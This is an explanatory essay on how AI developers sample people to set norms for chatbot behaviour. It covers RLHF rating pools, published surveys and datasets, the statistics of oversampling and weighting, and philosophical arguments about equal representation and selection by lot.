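# Who should be overrepresented when people are sampled to set norms for AI behaviour

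## How people are asked what AI systems should do

Norm elicitation is the practice of collecting people's judgments to decide how an AI system should behave. It is useful to the companies that build chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude because many requests have no agreed right answer. For example, people disagree about whether a chatbot should argue one side of the abortion debate, or how explicit a love scene may be. Most of these companies pay people to rate a chatbot's answers. Some also survey the public, and a few bring citizens together to discuss these questions. Anyone who gives judgments in one of these ways is a participant, paid or unpaid. Some participants are data workers, people whose paid job is to label, rate, write or moderate material for AI systems.

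No company can ask everyone, so each asks a sample meant to represent some target population, such as the adults of one country or the users of one product. A group is overrepresented when its share of the sample is larger than its share of the target population. This often happens by accident, but researchers also do it on purpose, which is called oversampling. Whether to oversample data workers, or people whom AI affects heavily, depends partly on how participants' judgments affect the finished model.

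### Ratings that train the model

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, first learns to predict text by training on a vast amount of human writing. At this stage it tends to reproduce whatever the writing contains, including the harmful parts. Developers then adjust it to human goals and values, a process they call alignment. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, describe reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as arguably the most common way to do this.

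Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks the method into four steps. People rank several of the model's possible outputs by a criterion such as harmfulness. Where several people have judged the same output, the designers combine their rankings. The designers use the result to build a reward model, a second program that can score any output. Finally, they adjust the language model by reinforcement learning until it tends to produce outputs that score well.

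In a common version, the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), and predicts that a person will prefer A with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). The best-fitting gap between the scores is about 0.85 if 70 per cent of raters prefer A, and zero if the raters split evenly. Replacing some raters with others who have different tastes changes the gap, which can change the model's later behaviour. A newer method, direct preference optimization, drops the last two of Coyne's steps and trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, so it depends on the raters just as much.

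Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, point out that a person's choice between two answers doesn't show why they made it, how strongly they felt, or whether they were thinking of their own taste or the public good. Developers then usually average the choices, including conflicting ones, into one reward model. Whom a company asks matters mostly when people disagree, because averaging favours the larger group of raters.

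### Written rules

The other main approach uses a published document that describes how an AI system should behave. Anthropic, which makes Claude, publishes *Claude's Constitution* (2026), and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes its Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which no user can override, from defaults, which a user can change. For example, a hard rule forbids helping someone build a bomb. The default is against abuse, but a user who asks for a mocking "roast" can usually have one.

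Written rules change a model's behaviour only through training. OpenAI's *Our approach to localization* says the company trains its models to follow the Model Spec, though OpenAI acknowledges that their behaviour can lag behind the text. Coyne describes Anthropic's constitutional AI as a method in which a language model, instead of human raters, judges outputs against written principles.

Company staff do most of the writing. Anyone at OpenAI may propose a change to the Spec, dozens of employees have contributed text, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final version. Outsiders contribute through feedback forms, published criticism and surveys. One exception is *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), which drew its principles from a representative sample of US adults. When staff do the writing, though, an editor normally decides how much weight to give the public's judgments.

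### OpenAI's survey of August 2025

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people who lived in 19 countries and were originally from more than 50. OpenAI required them to read English but let them write their reasons in their native language.

The participants did not review the Model Spec itself. Each saw between five and 20 prompts that OpenAI had written by machine and chosen because the ideal answer was debatable, and ranked four possible answers to each. OpenAI had generated three of the four to cover a realistic range of opinion, and took the last from an existing model, GPT-4o. Participants explained their rankings, scored a ready-made list of criteria and wrote criteria of their own. (OpenAI later reused the prompts for a dataset called CoVal.)

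To compare the public's views with the Spec, OpenAI had another model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers by how well they seemed to follow the Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, while disagreement was concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The model had already learned from data about human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the text of the Spec.

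OpenAI then tried two ways of turning disagreements into new wording. In one, a model looked for patterns of disagreement, drafted changes and kept those that brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read the responses as a whole and drafted changes by hand. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want a model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed.

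Internal reviewers at OpenAI checked the proposals against safety policy and product changes already under way. They also considered dangers, such as mass political manipulation, that a person judging one prompt at a time has no reason to think about. Proposals to change higher-level rules were less likely to be adopted. OpenAI adopted some changes, postponed others, and rejected others for reasons of principle or feasibility. It did not check with the participants that the final proposals matched what they had meant.

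About a third of the participants lived in the United States, which has a little over 4 per cent of the world's people. That is roughly eight times a proportional share, and it made a US resident about eleven times as likely to be in the sample as the average person elsewhere. OpenAI reports no decision to favour Americans, but it lists the English requirement as a source of selection bias. These multiples would be different if the target population were OpenAI's users, and the company writes both of the people it serves and of "all of humanity". Under either definition, the sample excluded people who could not read English, although nobody had argued that they should be excluded.

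### Two research datasets

Researchers who study how to train models on conflicting preferences often work from shared datasets. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe one in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid research tasks, and paid them £9 an hour. In late 2023 these participants filled in a survey and held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, rating the replies.

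The participants were born in 75 countries, but all spoke English, and Kirk and colleagues say the sample skews White, Western and educated. Part of the skew arose because they chose to study the UK and the US in more depth, using samples matched to the census. Prolific could provide such samples only in those two countries, and needed at least 300 people in each. These two countries, with about 5 per cent of the world's population, therefore supplied around 40 per cent of the participants. Elsewhere they ran 33 separate country studies, with quotas to stop the countries with the most Prolific workers from crowding out the rest.

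*PRISM-X* (2026) uses PRISM as the starting point for experiments on personalised models. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale examined the instructions that PRISM's participants wrote for an imaginary AI. Truthfulness came up in 49 per cent of them, and no other value reached a quarter. The people who asked for truthfulness meant different things by it. Some wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion and some wanted unpopular views. Participants also made opposing requests about other features, such as whether the AI should have a human-like manner.

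Community Alignment, a dataset from a team largely at Meta, is larger than PRISM. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, collected 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, against 1 per cent in PRISM. Participants came through a data-labelling platform, which paid $28 to $90 an hour depending on country and education. The researchers also identified a subset of 2,215 participants balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. They reserve the word "representative" for a separate survey of 15,000 people in the same five countries, which they also matched on education and region. Nobody in the dataset was recruited in Africa or East Asia, so even balanced samples from these five countries leave out a great many people if the target population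 is global.

In the 15,000-person survey, Zhang and colleagues also compared people's preferred answers with the answers that 21 models gave to the same everyday prompts. In English, the models' answers matched only 41 per cent of people's preferences, because nearly all the models leaned towards secular and individualist values. Choosing different participants cannot solve this problem, since people who want a religious answer cannot vote for one unless it is offered. The team therefore prompted the model to produce four answers reflecting different values, much as OpenAI did in its own survey.

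### Consultations published in 2026

Developers published several consultations in 2026, although the surveys and forums among them took place in 2025. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, held in November 2025 with Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash as partners, involved 503 people in the US and India. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Participants liked them for repetitive, low-risk work, were wary of them in medicine and finance, and grew more open to them when a person had to give final approval. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026), which helped to run that forum, also reported on a Meta forum about AI wearables, where small groups discussed a list of policy proposals and then questioned panels of competing experts. People have much more time to change their minds in such a forum than in a rating task.

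Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025. It asked about hopes, fears and regulation more than about the details of what a chatbot should say. Only 15 per cent of respondents trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed.

Anthropic has also held conversations with scholars, clergy and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* says the conversations might inform the content of Claude's constitution. Anthropic chose these people because their traditions have a long history of thought about good character, not as a sample of the public.

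### What the participants are for

Coyne argues that developers rarely say which reason they have in mind. He distinguishes three roles for participants (extension, evidence and authority), each of which calls for different people.

In the extension role, participants apply the designers' own judgment to more cases than the designers have time for. The right participants for this role are those who would answer as the designers would, so an unrepresentative pool is not a flaw. OpenAI's InstructGPT project, an early use of RLHF, screened its labellers partly for agreement with the researchers.

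In the evidence role, participants tell the designers something the designers don't know. If it is a fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct, the designers should look for expertise. For facts about harm, Coyne thinks a wide range of people matters more than exact proportions, because outsiders often fail to foresee how a decision will hurt someone. When the evidence is about what a community believes, such as whether it finds a song lyric offensive, the default is a proportional sample.

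Participants in the authority role are entitled to settle the matter, whether or not their answer is correct by some other standard. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature". Their authority depends on random, representative selection and on the developer agreeing to be bound by their decision, so an unrepresentative pool does the most damage in this role. Coyne still allows that minority groups may need some influence beyond what their numbers would give them.

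Coyne would use different roles for different norms: extension for a chatbot's tone, evidence for factual accuracy and offensiveness, and authority for whether the chatbot should take a stand on a political controversy. He regards extension and authority as incompatible, because a company cannot pick people for agreeing with it and then claim they speak for the public.

On these terms, OpenAI's 2025 participants supplied evidence. The company hoped to make its decisions more legitimate, but acknowledged that its reviewers could still overrule the participants. Authority in Coyne's full sense is rare, and none of the large samples described above quite meets his condition of random selection. Prolific workers, data-labelling hires and members of the online panel behind Anthropic's survey had all signed up beforehand. Quotas can correct a sample's mix of ages or ethnicities, but not for whatever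 made people sign up.

### A larger share of the sample, or more say in the result

A group can be overrepresented in a survey's sample or in its results, and Anthropic's survey overrepresented some states only in the sample. The company aimed for about 1,000 answers from most states, regardless of size. It got 232 from Alaska, about twice as many as the state's share of the population would give, and 1,902 from New York, less than two thirds of the proportional number. It then applied population weights, multipliers that return each group to its true share in the totals, so Alaskans have no extra influence on the national result. The additional Alaskan answers give a better estimate of what Alaskans think.

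Suppose that a group makes up 5 per cent of a population, that 90 per cent of its members support some rule for chatbots, and that 40 per cent of everyone else does. A researcher surveys 1,000 people and includes 200 from the group. Counted as they stand, the answers show 50 per cent support. With population weights, each member of the group counts for 0.25 and each other person for about 1.19, and support falls to 42.5 per cent. (Weights of this kind cost some precision, which statisticians measure by the design effect.)

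The researcher could also give the group more say without interviewing more of its members. If each of the group's 50 people in a proportional sample counted 4.75 times, the result would again be 50 per cent. A multiplier that makes a group count for more or less than its share of the population is an influence weight. Unlike a population weight, it needs a moral or political defence.

In training, oversampling a group to understand it better is easy to confuse with giving it more influence. If every comparison counts once when developers fit a reward model, a group's influence is its share of the comparisons, and a person who ranks 20 prompts has four times the influence of a person who ranks five. A developer who oversamples a group only to understand it better, and then trains on the raw data, gives that group extra influence without deciding to.

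## What oversampling a group does to an estimate

Suppose a company wants to know whether people support some rule for its chatbot, and can afford to question 1,000 of them. The company especially wants to know what one group thinks, and that group makes up 5 per cent of the population. If it picks people entirely at random, it will get about 50 members of the group and 950 others.

Pollsters express a survey's precision as a margin of error on either side of the estimate, giving a range that should contain the true figure 95 times in 100. For a random sample of n people, of whom a share p support the rule, the margin is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). It is widest when opinion divides evenly, at ±3.1 percentage points for 1,000 people and about ±14 for 50. If half of the 50 members supported the rule, support in the whole group could plausibly be from 36 to 64 per cent, so the company would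 know the group's opinion much less precisely than the population's.

### How many members to include

The company can set the number of members in the sample instead of leaving it to chance. In stratified sampling, a researcher divides the population into groups that don't overlap (strata), draws a random sample from each, and combines the results, weighting each group's result by its share of the population. Each group adds W²S²/n to the variance of the combined estimate, where W is the group's share of the population, S is the standard deviation of its answers (a measure of how much its members disagree), and n is the number of members questioned.

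Proportional allocation gives each group the same share of the sample as it has of the population. Kalton, Brick and Lê show in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design* that this makes the overall estimate at least as precise as one from a simple random sample, and more precise when the groups hold different views. In the example, proportional allocation still yields only 50 members.

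Neyman allocation minimises the error in the overall estimate. It makes each group's sample proportional to W × S, the group's share of the population times the standard deviation of its answers. *Sample allocation for efficient model-based small area estimation* points out that this favours large groups whose members disagree. For a yes-or-no question, S is √(p(1 − p)). If 80 per cent of the group and 40 per cent of everyone else back the rule, S is 0.40 in the group and 0.49 outside it, and Neyman allocation calls for 41 members, fewer than the proportional number. If the group divided evenly and only 5 per cent of other people backed the rule, it would call for 108. The company would have to guess these percentages before running the survey. Neyman allocation is popular in surveys of businesses, where the spread of answers differs greatly between large and small firms, but it oversamples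 a small group only when that reduces the error in the overall estimate.

Other rules give up some overall precision to learn more about small groups. The best known is power allocation, which M. D. Bankier proposed in 1988. *Model-assisted optimal allocation for planned domains using composite estimation* (Molefe and Clark, 2015) sets out a simple version, in which each group's sample is proportional to its population raised to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 1 gives proportional allocation, a power of 0 gives every group the same number, and a power of one half gives square-root allocation. In the example, √0.05 is 0.224 and √0.95 is 0.975, so square-root allocation gives the smaller group 0.224/(0.224 + 0.975) of the sample, or about 187 people, and its margin of error falls to ±7.2 points.

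Bankier advised choosing the power according to how much each estimate matters, and no statistical test can replace that judgment. Molefe and Clark compared several rules on the 26 cantons of Switzerland, whose populations range from 15,000 to 1.23 million. Proportional allocation did about twice as badly as equal sample sizes when they counted every canton's error equally, but about twice as well when they multiplied each canton's error by the square of its population.

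The statistician Leslie Kish proposed a compromise for surveys in which the overall estimate and the group estimates matter equally. With H groups, each group's sample is proportional to √(W² + 1/H²). A company might instead pick a round number, such as 300. The table shows the result of each choice in the example, using the widest margins.

| Rule | Members among the 1,000 | Margin for the group | Margin for the population | Effective sample size |
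|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 50 | ±14 | ±3.1 | 1,000 |
| Square root | 187 | ±7.2 | ±3.3 | 890 |
| Round number | 300 | ±5.7 | ±3.5 | 771 |
| Kish's compromise | 319 | ±5.5 | ±3.6 | 750 |
| Equal | 500 | ±4.4 | ±4.2 | 552 |

The margin of error for the population grows because each additional member of the group replaces someone from the other 95 per cent. A company with a larger budget could instead keep its 950 other people and add 250 members, which would make its overall estimate very slightly more precise than before.

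### What the weights cost

Oversampling a group makes the population weights unequal, which makes the survey's overall estimate less precise. The design effect measures this loss as the variance of the estimate divided by the variance that a simple random sample of the same size would give. Dividing the number of people surveyed by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of randomly chosen people who would have given the same precision.

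Kish's approximation estimates the design effect from the weights alone, as 1 + cv², where cv is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. With 300 members in the example, each member gets a weight of 0.05/0.30, or 0.167, and everyone else gets 0.95/0.70, or 1.357. These weights have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.546, so the design effect is about 1.30 and the effective sample size is about 771.

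Oversampling a small group increases the variance of an estimate for the whole population less than oversampling a large group to the same degree. In a table by Kalton and colleagues, sampling one group at 20 times the rate of the rest gives a design effect of 1.86 if that group is 5 per cent of the population, and 5.51 if it is half.

Kish's approximation can mislead because it assumes that opinions vary about equally within every group, and it can never give a value below 1. Kalton and colleagues give an example in which a fifth of the population supplies half of the sample. The approximation gives a design effect of 1.36. But if half of the oversampled group has some characteristic and only 5 per cent of other people do, the true figure is 0.67, so oversampling has made the overall estimate more precise. Similarly, if the 5 per cent group divided evenly over a rule that only 5 per cent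 of other people supported, the design with 300 members would have a true design effect of about 0.94, compared with Kish's 1.30. *Design Effects in Surveys that Require Oversampling of Certain Subpopulations* (Srinath, 2013) reports design effects from 0.88 to 1.09 for a much milder oversample of a group that was 20 per cent of the population, depending only on how opinions differed between the group and everyone else.

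The approximation also assumes that the weights are unrelated to the answers. Elliott (2011) warns in *An Introduction to Sampling and Weighting* that the approximation overstates the loss of precision when the weights predict the answers well. Kalton and colleagues give the example of a survey weighted to match the known numbers of men and women. Its estimate of the proportion of women has no sampling error, but Kish's approximation still gives a loss of precision.

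Finally, the approximation accounts only for the weights. Researchers often survey several people in one neighbourhood, and neighbours tend to give similar answers. If researchers take b people from each neighbourhood and the correlation between neighbours' answers is ρ, this alone produces a design effect of 1 + (b − 1)ρ. The same formula applies when one person rates many chatbot answers. If each of 1,000 people rates 20 answers, and the correlation between one person's ratings is 0.05, the design effect is 1.95. The 20,000 ratings then give about as much precision as 10,300 independent ones.

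### The same survey with and without weights

In the earlier case, 80 per cent of the group and 40 per cent of everyone else back the rule. Support in the whole population is 0.05 × 80 + 0.95 × 40, or 42 per cent. A sample with 300 members of the group also gives 42 per cent if the company applies population weights. If the company just counts the answers, it gets 0.30 × 80 + 0.70 × 40, or 52 per cent, and reports a majority for a rule that most people don't support. The unweighted count shows a majority whenever the sample includes more than 250 members of the group.

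With population weights, the total would rise by only 5 points even if support within the group went from 0% to 100%. Each of the 300 members counts for a sixth as much as a member would in a proportional sample. But the company can now be confident that a large majority of members support the rule, and can see that they disagree with most other people.

The contrast is sharper for a very small group. If a group makes up 0.1 per cent of the population, a random sample of 1,000 people would include one member on average, and more than a third of such samples would include none. If the company includes 100 members instead, it can estimate their opinion to within about ±10 points. The effective sample size for the population falls only to about 902, a loss of little more than the 100 interviews moved to the group. But each member now has a weight of 0.01, while each other person has a weight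 of 1.11. Even if the group is unanimous, it can move the weighted total by at most 0.1 of a point, which is far less than the survey's margin of error, compared with 10 points without weights.

The group's answers might still change the company's decision, but only if someone looks at them separately. A company that will only publish or act on a single overall percentage has little reason to oversample any group, except where Neyman allocation would require it.

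### New Zealand's health survey

The New Zealand Health Survey has oversampled ethnic minorities for years, and its managers have published the drawbacks. The New Zealand Ministry of Health's *Methodology Report 2024/25* (2025) describes interviews with 9,253 adults, almost all face to face. The survey samples neighbourhoods across the country, giving a higher chance to those with more Pacific or Asian residents, and also takes addresses from the electoral roll where someone has reported Māori ancestry. Interviewers then choose one adult at random from each address, Māori or not, so that statisticians can calculate each person's chance of being selected.

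Māori were 15 per cent of adults and 21 per cent of those interviewed, and Pacific people were 6.7 per cent of adults and 7.4 per cent of those interviewed. The survey was also meant to oversample Asian adults, but they were 18 per cent of the population and only 14 per cent of those interviewed.

Clark, Templeton and McNicholas (2013), in *Developing the design of a continuous national health survey for New Zealand*, found similar problems in the design's first year. They had used square-root allocation to divide the sample among health districts, so that small districts would get usable estimates. But Pacific and Asian people live disproportionately in the large districts, so the rule reduced their numbers in the sample. Interviewing one adult per household reduced them further, because their households tend to be larger. And neighbourhoods with many Māori residents tend to have fewer Asian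 residents, so targeting one group nearly cancelled the targeting of the other. Within districts, the oversampling cut the variance of estimates by about 19 per cent for Māori and 26 per cent for Pacific people, but by only 4 per cent for Asian people. It raised the variance of estimates for all adults by about 17 per cent, an increase that Clark and colleagues considered broadly in line with the survey's priorities.

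In 2024/25 the final weights, meaning the number of adults each respondent stood for, ranged from 38 to 2,500. Their coefficient of variation was 90 per cent, so Kish's approximation gives a design effect of 1.8 and an effective sample size of roughly 5,100. Oversampling minorities caused only part of this variation. In the first year, interviewing one adult per household made the weights vary more than the ethnic targeting did. The true design effects also differed greatly between questions. For all adults, Clark and colleagues found 1.35 for diagnosed diabetes and 8.15 for physical activity, on which people in the same neighbourhood gave much more similar answers.

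Even this survey depends on adjustment. The people interviewed represented only 57 per cent of New Zealand's adults before the Ministry of Health matched the survey's weights to population counts.

### Mistakes about who belongs

These calculations assume the company knows who is in the group. Suppose a fifth of the 300 people counted as members are outsiders, 40 per cent of whom support the rule. The group's measured support then falls from 80 to 72 per cent, an error larger than the ±5.7-point margin. The weighted total falls only from 42 to 41.6 per cent. Misclassification therefore mainly distorts the group's own estimate, which oversampling was meant to improve.

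The opposite mistake is to miss people who belong to the group. In 2006/07 the New Zealand survey asked one adult to report the ethnicity of everyone in the household, and used the answers to select more people from minorities. Clark and colleagues say this method missed around 20 per cent of Māori, and the survey later dropped it. In the example, a member the company files under "everyone else" has a weight of 1.357 instead of 0.167, and so counts about eight times as much as a member it classified correctly.

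Researchers who have no list of a group's members often sample more heavily in places where the group is common. They find more members this way, but members who live elsewhere have a smaller chance of selection and need much larger weights. *Disproportionate Sampling for Population Subgroups in Telephone Surveys* (Kalsbeek, Boyle and colleagues, 2007) compares the number of members found with the effective sample size and advises caution about such designs.

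### Small groups within groups

People belong to many groups at once. New Zealand counts a person in every ethnic group they report, so the numbers for its groups add up to more than the number interviewed. Suppose that a company oversamples one 5 per cent group and later wants to study the members who also belong to a second, unrelated 5 per cent group. If it interviewed 300 members of the first group, about 15 would also belong to the second, and the margin of error for them would be about ±25 points. If three of the 15 supported a rule, the standard error would be about half of the estimate. New Zealand's Ministry of Health attaches a warning to any estimate whose standard error is more than 30 per cent of its value. The company could oversample the overlap as well, but each new combination leaves fewer interviews for everyone else.

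Another remedy is a composite estimator, which averages a small group's own result with the result for the whole population, and relies more on the population when the group's sample is small. Molefe and Clark assumed in their Swiss test that differences between cantons explained 2.5 per cent of the variation in answers. Under that assumption, and with 50 members in the sample, the best mixture gives the population result a weight of 44 per cent. The group with 80 per cent support for the rule would appear, on average, to have 63 per cent. With 300 members the figure would be 76 per cent. The method reduces the typical error across many groups, but it makes an unusual group look more like the majority, and the company may have wanted to hear from that group because its opinions are unusual.

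### Very large weights

When a few people have very large weights, an estimate can depend heavily on their answers. Elliott describes a survey of Cambodians in Long Beach, California, in which an expert first judged which households were likely to be Cambodian. Researchers included all the likely households and a quarter of the unlikely ones. Only 4 per cent of the eventual respondents came from unlikely households, but each needed four times the weight of the others, which raised the design effect to 1.26. The weights corrected so little bias that, by Elliott's calculation, using them would have increased the total error of every type of estimate tested.

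Kalton and colleagues suggest that researchers facing a large loss of precision might merge some weighting groups or trim (cap) the largest weights. Trimming makes estimates steadier but brings back some of the bias that the weights were there to remove. In the design with 300 members, each outsider counts 8.1 times as much as a member. If the company capped that ratio at 4, the effective sample size would rise from 771 to 836. But the group would then make up 9.7 per cent of the weighted total, nearly twice its true share, without anyone having argued that it should, and measured support for the rule would rise from 42 to 43.9 per cent.

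### People who select themselves

Margins of error apply to random samples, but most people who judge chatbot answers signed up beforehand. Population weights don't remove this difference because, as Elliott writes, they "cannot turn a convenience sample into a probability sample".

If people who join panels think differently from people who don't, the estimate is biased, and Elliott gives a formula for how much this reduces the accuracy of a sample. If δ is the bias divided by the standard deviation of the answers, a sample of n people is only as accurate as an unbiased random sample of n/(1 + nδ²) people. Suppose panel members in the 5 per cent group differ from the rest of the group by 5 percentage points on an evenly divided question, which makes δ equal to 0.1. Fifty panel members are then worth about 33 randomly sampled people, and 300 are worth 75. However many the company recruits,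 they will never be worth more than 100. Once the sample is near that limit, money would do more good spent on finding group members who don't use panels than on recruiting more who do.

Some panel members also lie about who they are. Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, found that people who rush through online surveys for the reward disproportionately claim to be young or Hispanic. In its 2023 comparison, errors for those groups were on average nearly twice as large as for the general population. In an earlier Pew experiment, 12 per cent of opt-in respondents under 30 claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Pew suspects that such people choose an identity that will get them past screening questions. If so, a survey that advertises for members of a particular group also attracts impostors.

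False claims of membership matter most for small groups. Suppose that 2 per cent of non-members would claim to belong to a given group. In a panel of 1,000 people, a group that makes up 5 per cent of the population would have 50 real members and 19 false ones. A group that makes up 0.1 per cent would have one real member and about 20 false ones, and recruiting more people who claim to belong would not improve that proportion.

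Dishonest respondents are hard to screen out. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) tested three methods, and matching people to voter records increased the error because it removed genuine respondents. For its own surveys, Pew instead picks households at random from address lists, which stops anyone from opening several accounts, according to the news report *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026). But if a group makes up 0.1 per cent of the population, a company would have to contact about 100,000 people at random to find 100 members.

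A list of members can bring that cost down without giving up random selection. Elliott describes a telephone survey of Chinese Americans that combines random dialling with phone-book entries under Chinese surnames. The random calls give people missing from the phone-book list a known chance of selection, so the researchers can weight the two sources together. In Elliott's example, 1,000 interviews from random dialling and 2,700 from the list are about as informative as 2,175 from random dialling alone. The listed interviews therefore save money if each costs less than 43 per cent as much as a random one.

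## The case for representing everyone equally

Supporters of equal representation think each person's judgment should count once, so no group should have more influence over an AI system than its size warrants. They can accept oversampling data workers, or any other group, to get a better estimate of that group's views. They reject both influence weights and training a model on the raw answers of an oversampled group.

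### Equal respect

A public decision can be correct and still treat the people who live under it unfairly. Marmor (2003) argues this in *Authority, Equality and Democracy* with the example of a father who books a skiing holiday without asking his teenage daughter. The father has thought about her interests and chosen well, but she still has a legitimate complaint.

Marmor traces the complaint to autonomy, people's ability to shape their lives by their own choices. People differ in how well they use that ability, and John Stuart Mill proposed giving educated people more votes. Marmor replies that the state owes people respect as citizens, and that citizens have equal rights, however well they use them. But he thinks this reply is incomplete, because autonomy matters most where choosing for yourself is more important than choosing correctly, and much of politics isn't like that.

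A common way to fill the gap is to argue that nobody may impose an answer on the rest because reasonable people disagree about what is good and just. Marmor thinks this argument covers too few cases, since many public decisions involve no disagreement of principle. It also apparently implies that a society whose members shared the same values would need less democracy. He argues from scarcity instead. A society can't make every way of life equally easy, so a decision that helps one usually makes another harder, and the power to make such decisions is itself a good that people should share fairly. He cites the philosopher Thomas Christiano, who holds that conflicts of interest, rather than conflicts of judgment, create the need for democracy.

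Some rules for chatbots create this kind of competition. If a chatbot presents a religious teaching as one opinion among several, some believers lose and some secular users gain. Giving either side extra weight implies that the other side's interests matter less or that its judgment is worse, which the other side has no reason to accept. Letting users adjust settings removes some of these conflicts, but not those over hard rules or over what a chatbot tells other people.

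Marmor limits the argument to the basic structure of society. He says it doesn't apply without qualification to a faculty meeting or a condominium association. A company's rules for its own product might be closer to these cases.

### Whether companies owe anyone a say

If companies don't owe people a say in their rules, they don't owe them an equal say. In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes the call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that it doesn't answer a real demand for legitimacy, duplicates existing institutions, uses resources in ways that lead to injustice, creates moral blind spots, and is the wrong response to the injustices that motivate it. He would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

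Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, reply to Himmelreich's argument about legitimacy. He argues that participation is slow and expensive and can make decisions worse, so it needs a special justification, such as coercive power or pervasive effects on people's lives. Himmelreich thinks AI adds neither, because courts that use AI were already coercive and the pervasive effects come from the structure of society. Maas and Moreno Inglés answer that people can no longer opt out of AI once hospitals, banks and courts depend on it, and that developers' values become part of those institutions. They accept that participation takes a lot of time and money, and favour involving representative groups instead of everyone. Their reply is more convincing for a court's risk-scoring system than for a chatbot that a user can close.

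In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) argue that the case for democratic alignment depends largely on whether people have alternatives. If anyone could prove which rules were correct, the proof would justify imposing them. Since nobody can, supporters of democratic alignment hope that a fair procedure will justify the rules instead. Steingrüber and Baum think the most promising version of this argument is about coercion. Suppose an AI assistant refuses to buy meat. A user who can easily buy it elsewhere is no more coerced than a customer in a vegan shop, but if everyone had to shop through that assistant, its designers would be forcing their values on people.

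The argument depends on four claims: that designers can coerce people in this way, that the coercion would be unjustified, that a democratic procedure would justify it, and that a procedure led by experts could not prevent it. Steingrüber and Baum see problems with all four. For example, a democratic procedure rests on the assumption that votes should be equal, which some people could reasonably reject. The rules that everyone can agree on may also be too few to govern an AI system. And if several systems with different values are available, people can avoid coercion without any vote. Steingrüber and Baum suggest combining expert judgment with public participation, at least for some uses, and guarding against monopolies.

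They also examine the argument that large groups make more accurate decisions. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if 1,001 people judge independently and each is right 55 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 99.9 per cent of the time. If each is right only 45 per cent of the time, the majority is almost always wrong. The theorem assumes that people judge independently, but real voters influence one another. It also assumes that there is a correct answer, which some supporters of democratic alignment doubt. The same theorem could also be used to argue for a large panel of experts.

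The case for an equal say is therefore strongest for rules that people can't easily avoid, such as a refusal shared by every major chatbot, and weak for the tone of one product among many. Even when a company doesn't owe people a say, it can still consult them as a source of evidence.

### Choosing people by lot

When everyone has an equal claim to take part and there are only a few places, a lottery is an obvious way to share them out. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, review what political theorists have written about sortition, the selection of decision-makers by lot. Fredrik Engelstad considered equality, in the form of equal chances, the strongest moral argument for it. Peter Stone argues that a lottery with equal chances is the only just way to distribute an office among people with equal claims to it. A member chosen this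 way has a standing that a hired rater lacks, because everyone else had the same chance of being in the room. (Coyne's authority role depends on this.)

Stone adds that a lottery stops the people in charge from picking members who suit them, and stops outsiders from bribing members in advance, since nobody knows who they will be. AI companies have a similar temptation to pick people who suit them, because a company could report a majority for an unpopular rule just by oversampling a sympathetic group and leaving out the population weights. If a company is allowed to overrepresent groups for moral reasons, it will often be able to find a moral reason to favour the group whose answers it likes. Outsiders can check equal representation more easily, by comparing a sample with the census, though this doesn't stop a company from wording the questions to get the answers it wants.

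### How citizens' assemblies do it

A citizens' assembly is a panel of randomly selected people who discuss a public question and make recommendations. By 2016 Irish politicians had long avoided the subject of abortion, and Scientific American's *Citizens’ Assemblies Are Upgrading Democracy* recounts how a group of ordinary people ended the deadlock. Flanigan and colleagues say two Irish assemblies led to the legalisation of same-sex marriage and abortion.

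A simple lottery for k places among n people gives each person a chance of k/n. But *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) points out that it can leave a group out entirely. On a panel of 40, a group that makes up 5 per cent of the population would have no member about 13 per cent of the time. Most people also decline to take part. Response rates typically average between 2 and 5 per cent, and graduates accept more often than others. Organisers therefore invite thousands of people at random and draw a panel from the volunteers that meets quotas, such as 19 to 21 women among 40 members.

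Quotas can make people's chances of selection unequal. In an example from Flanigan and colleagues, two young women, a young man, an old man and an old woman volunteer for three places. The quotas require two young members and one old member, with at least one man and one woman. The three young people share two places, so their average chance is 2/3, while the two old people share one place, so their average chance is 1/2. No lottery that meets the quotas can close that gap. LEGACY, an algorithm that the UK's Sortition Foundation once used, added an avoidable gap by giving the old man a chance of 2/3 and the old woman only 1/3.

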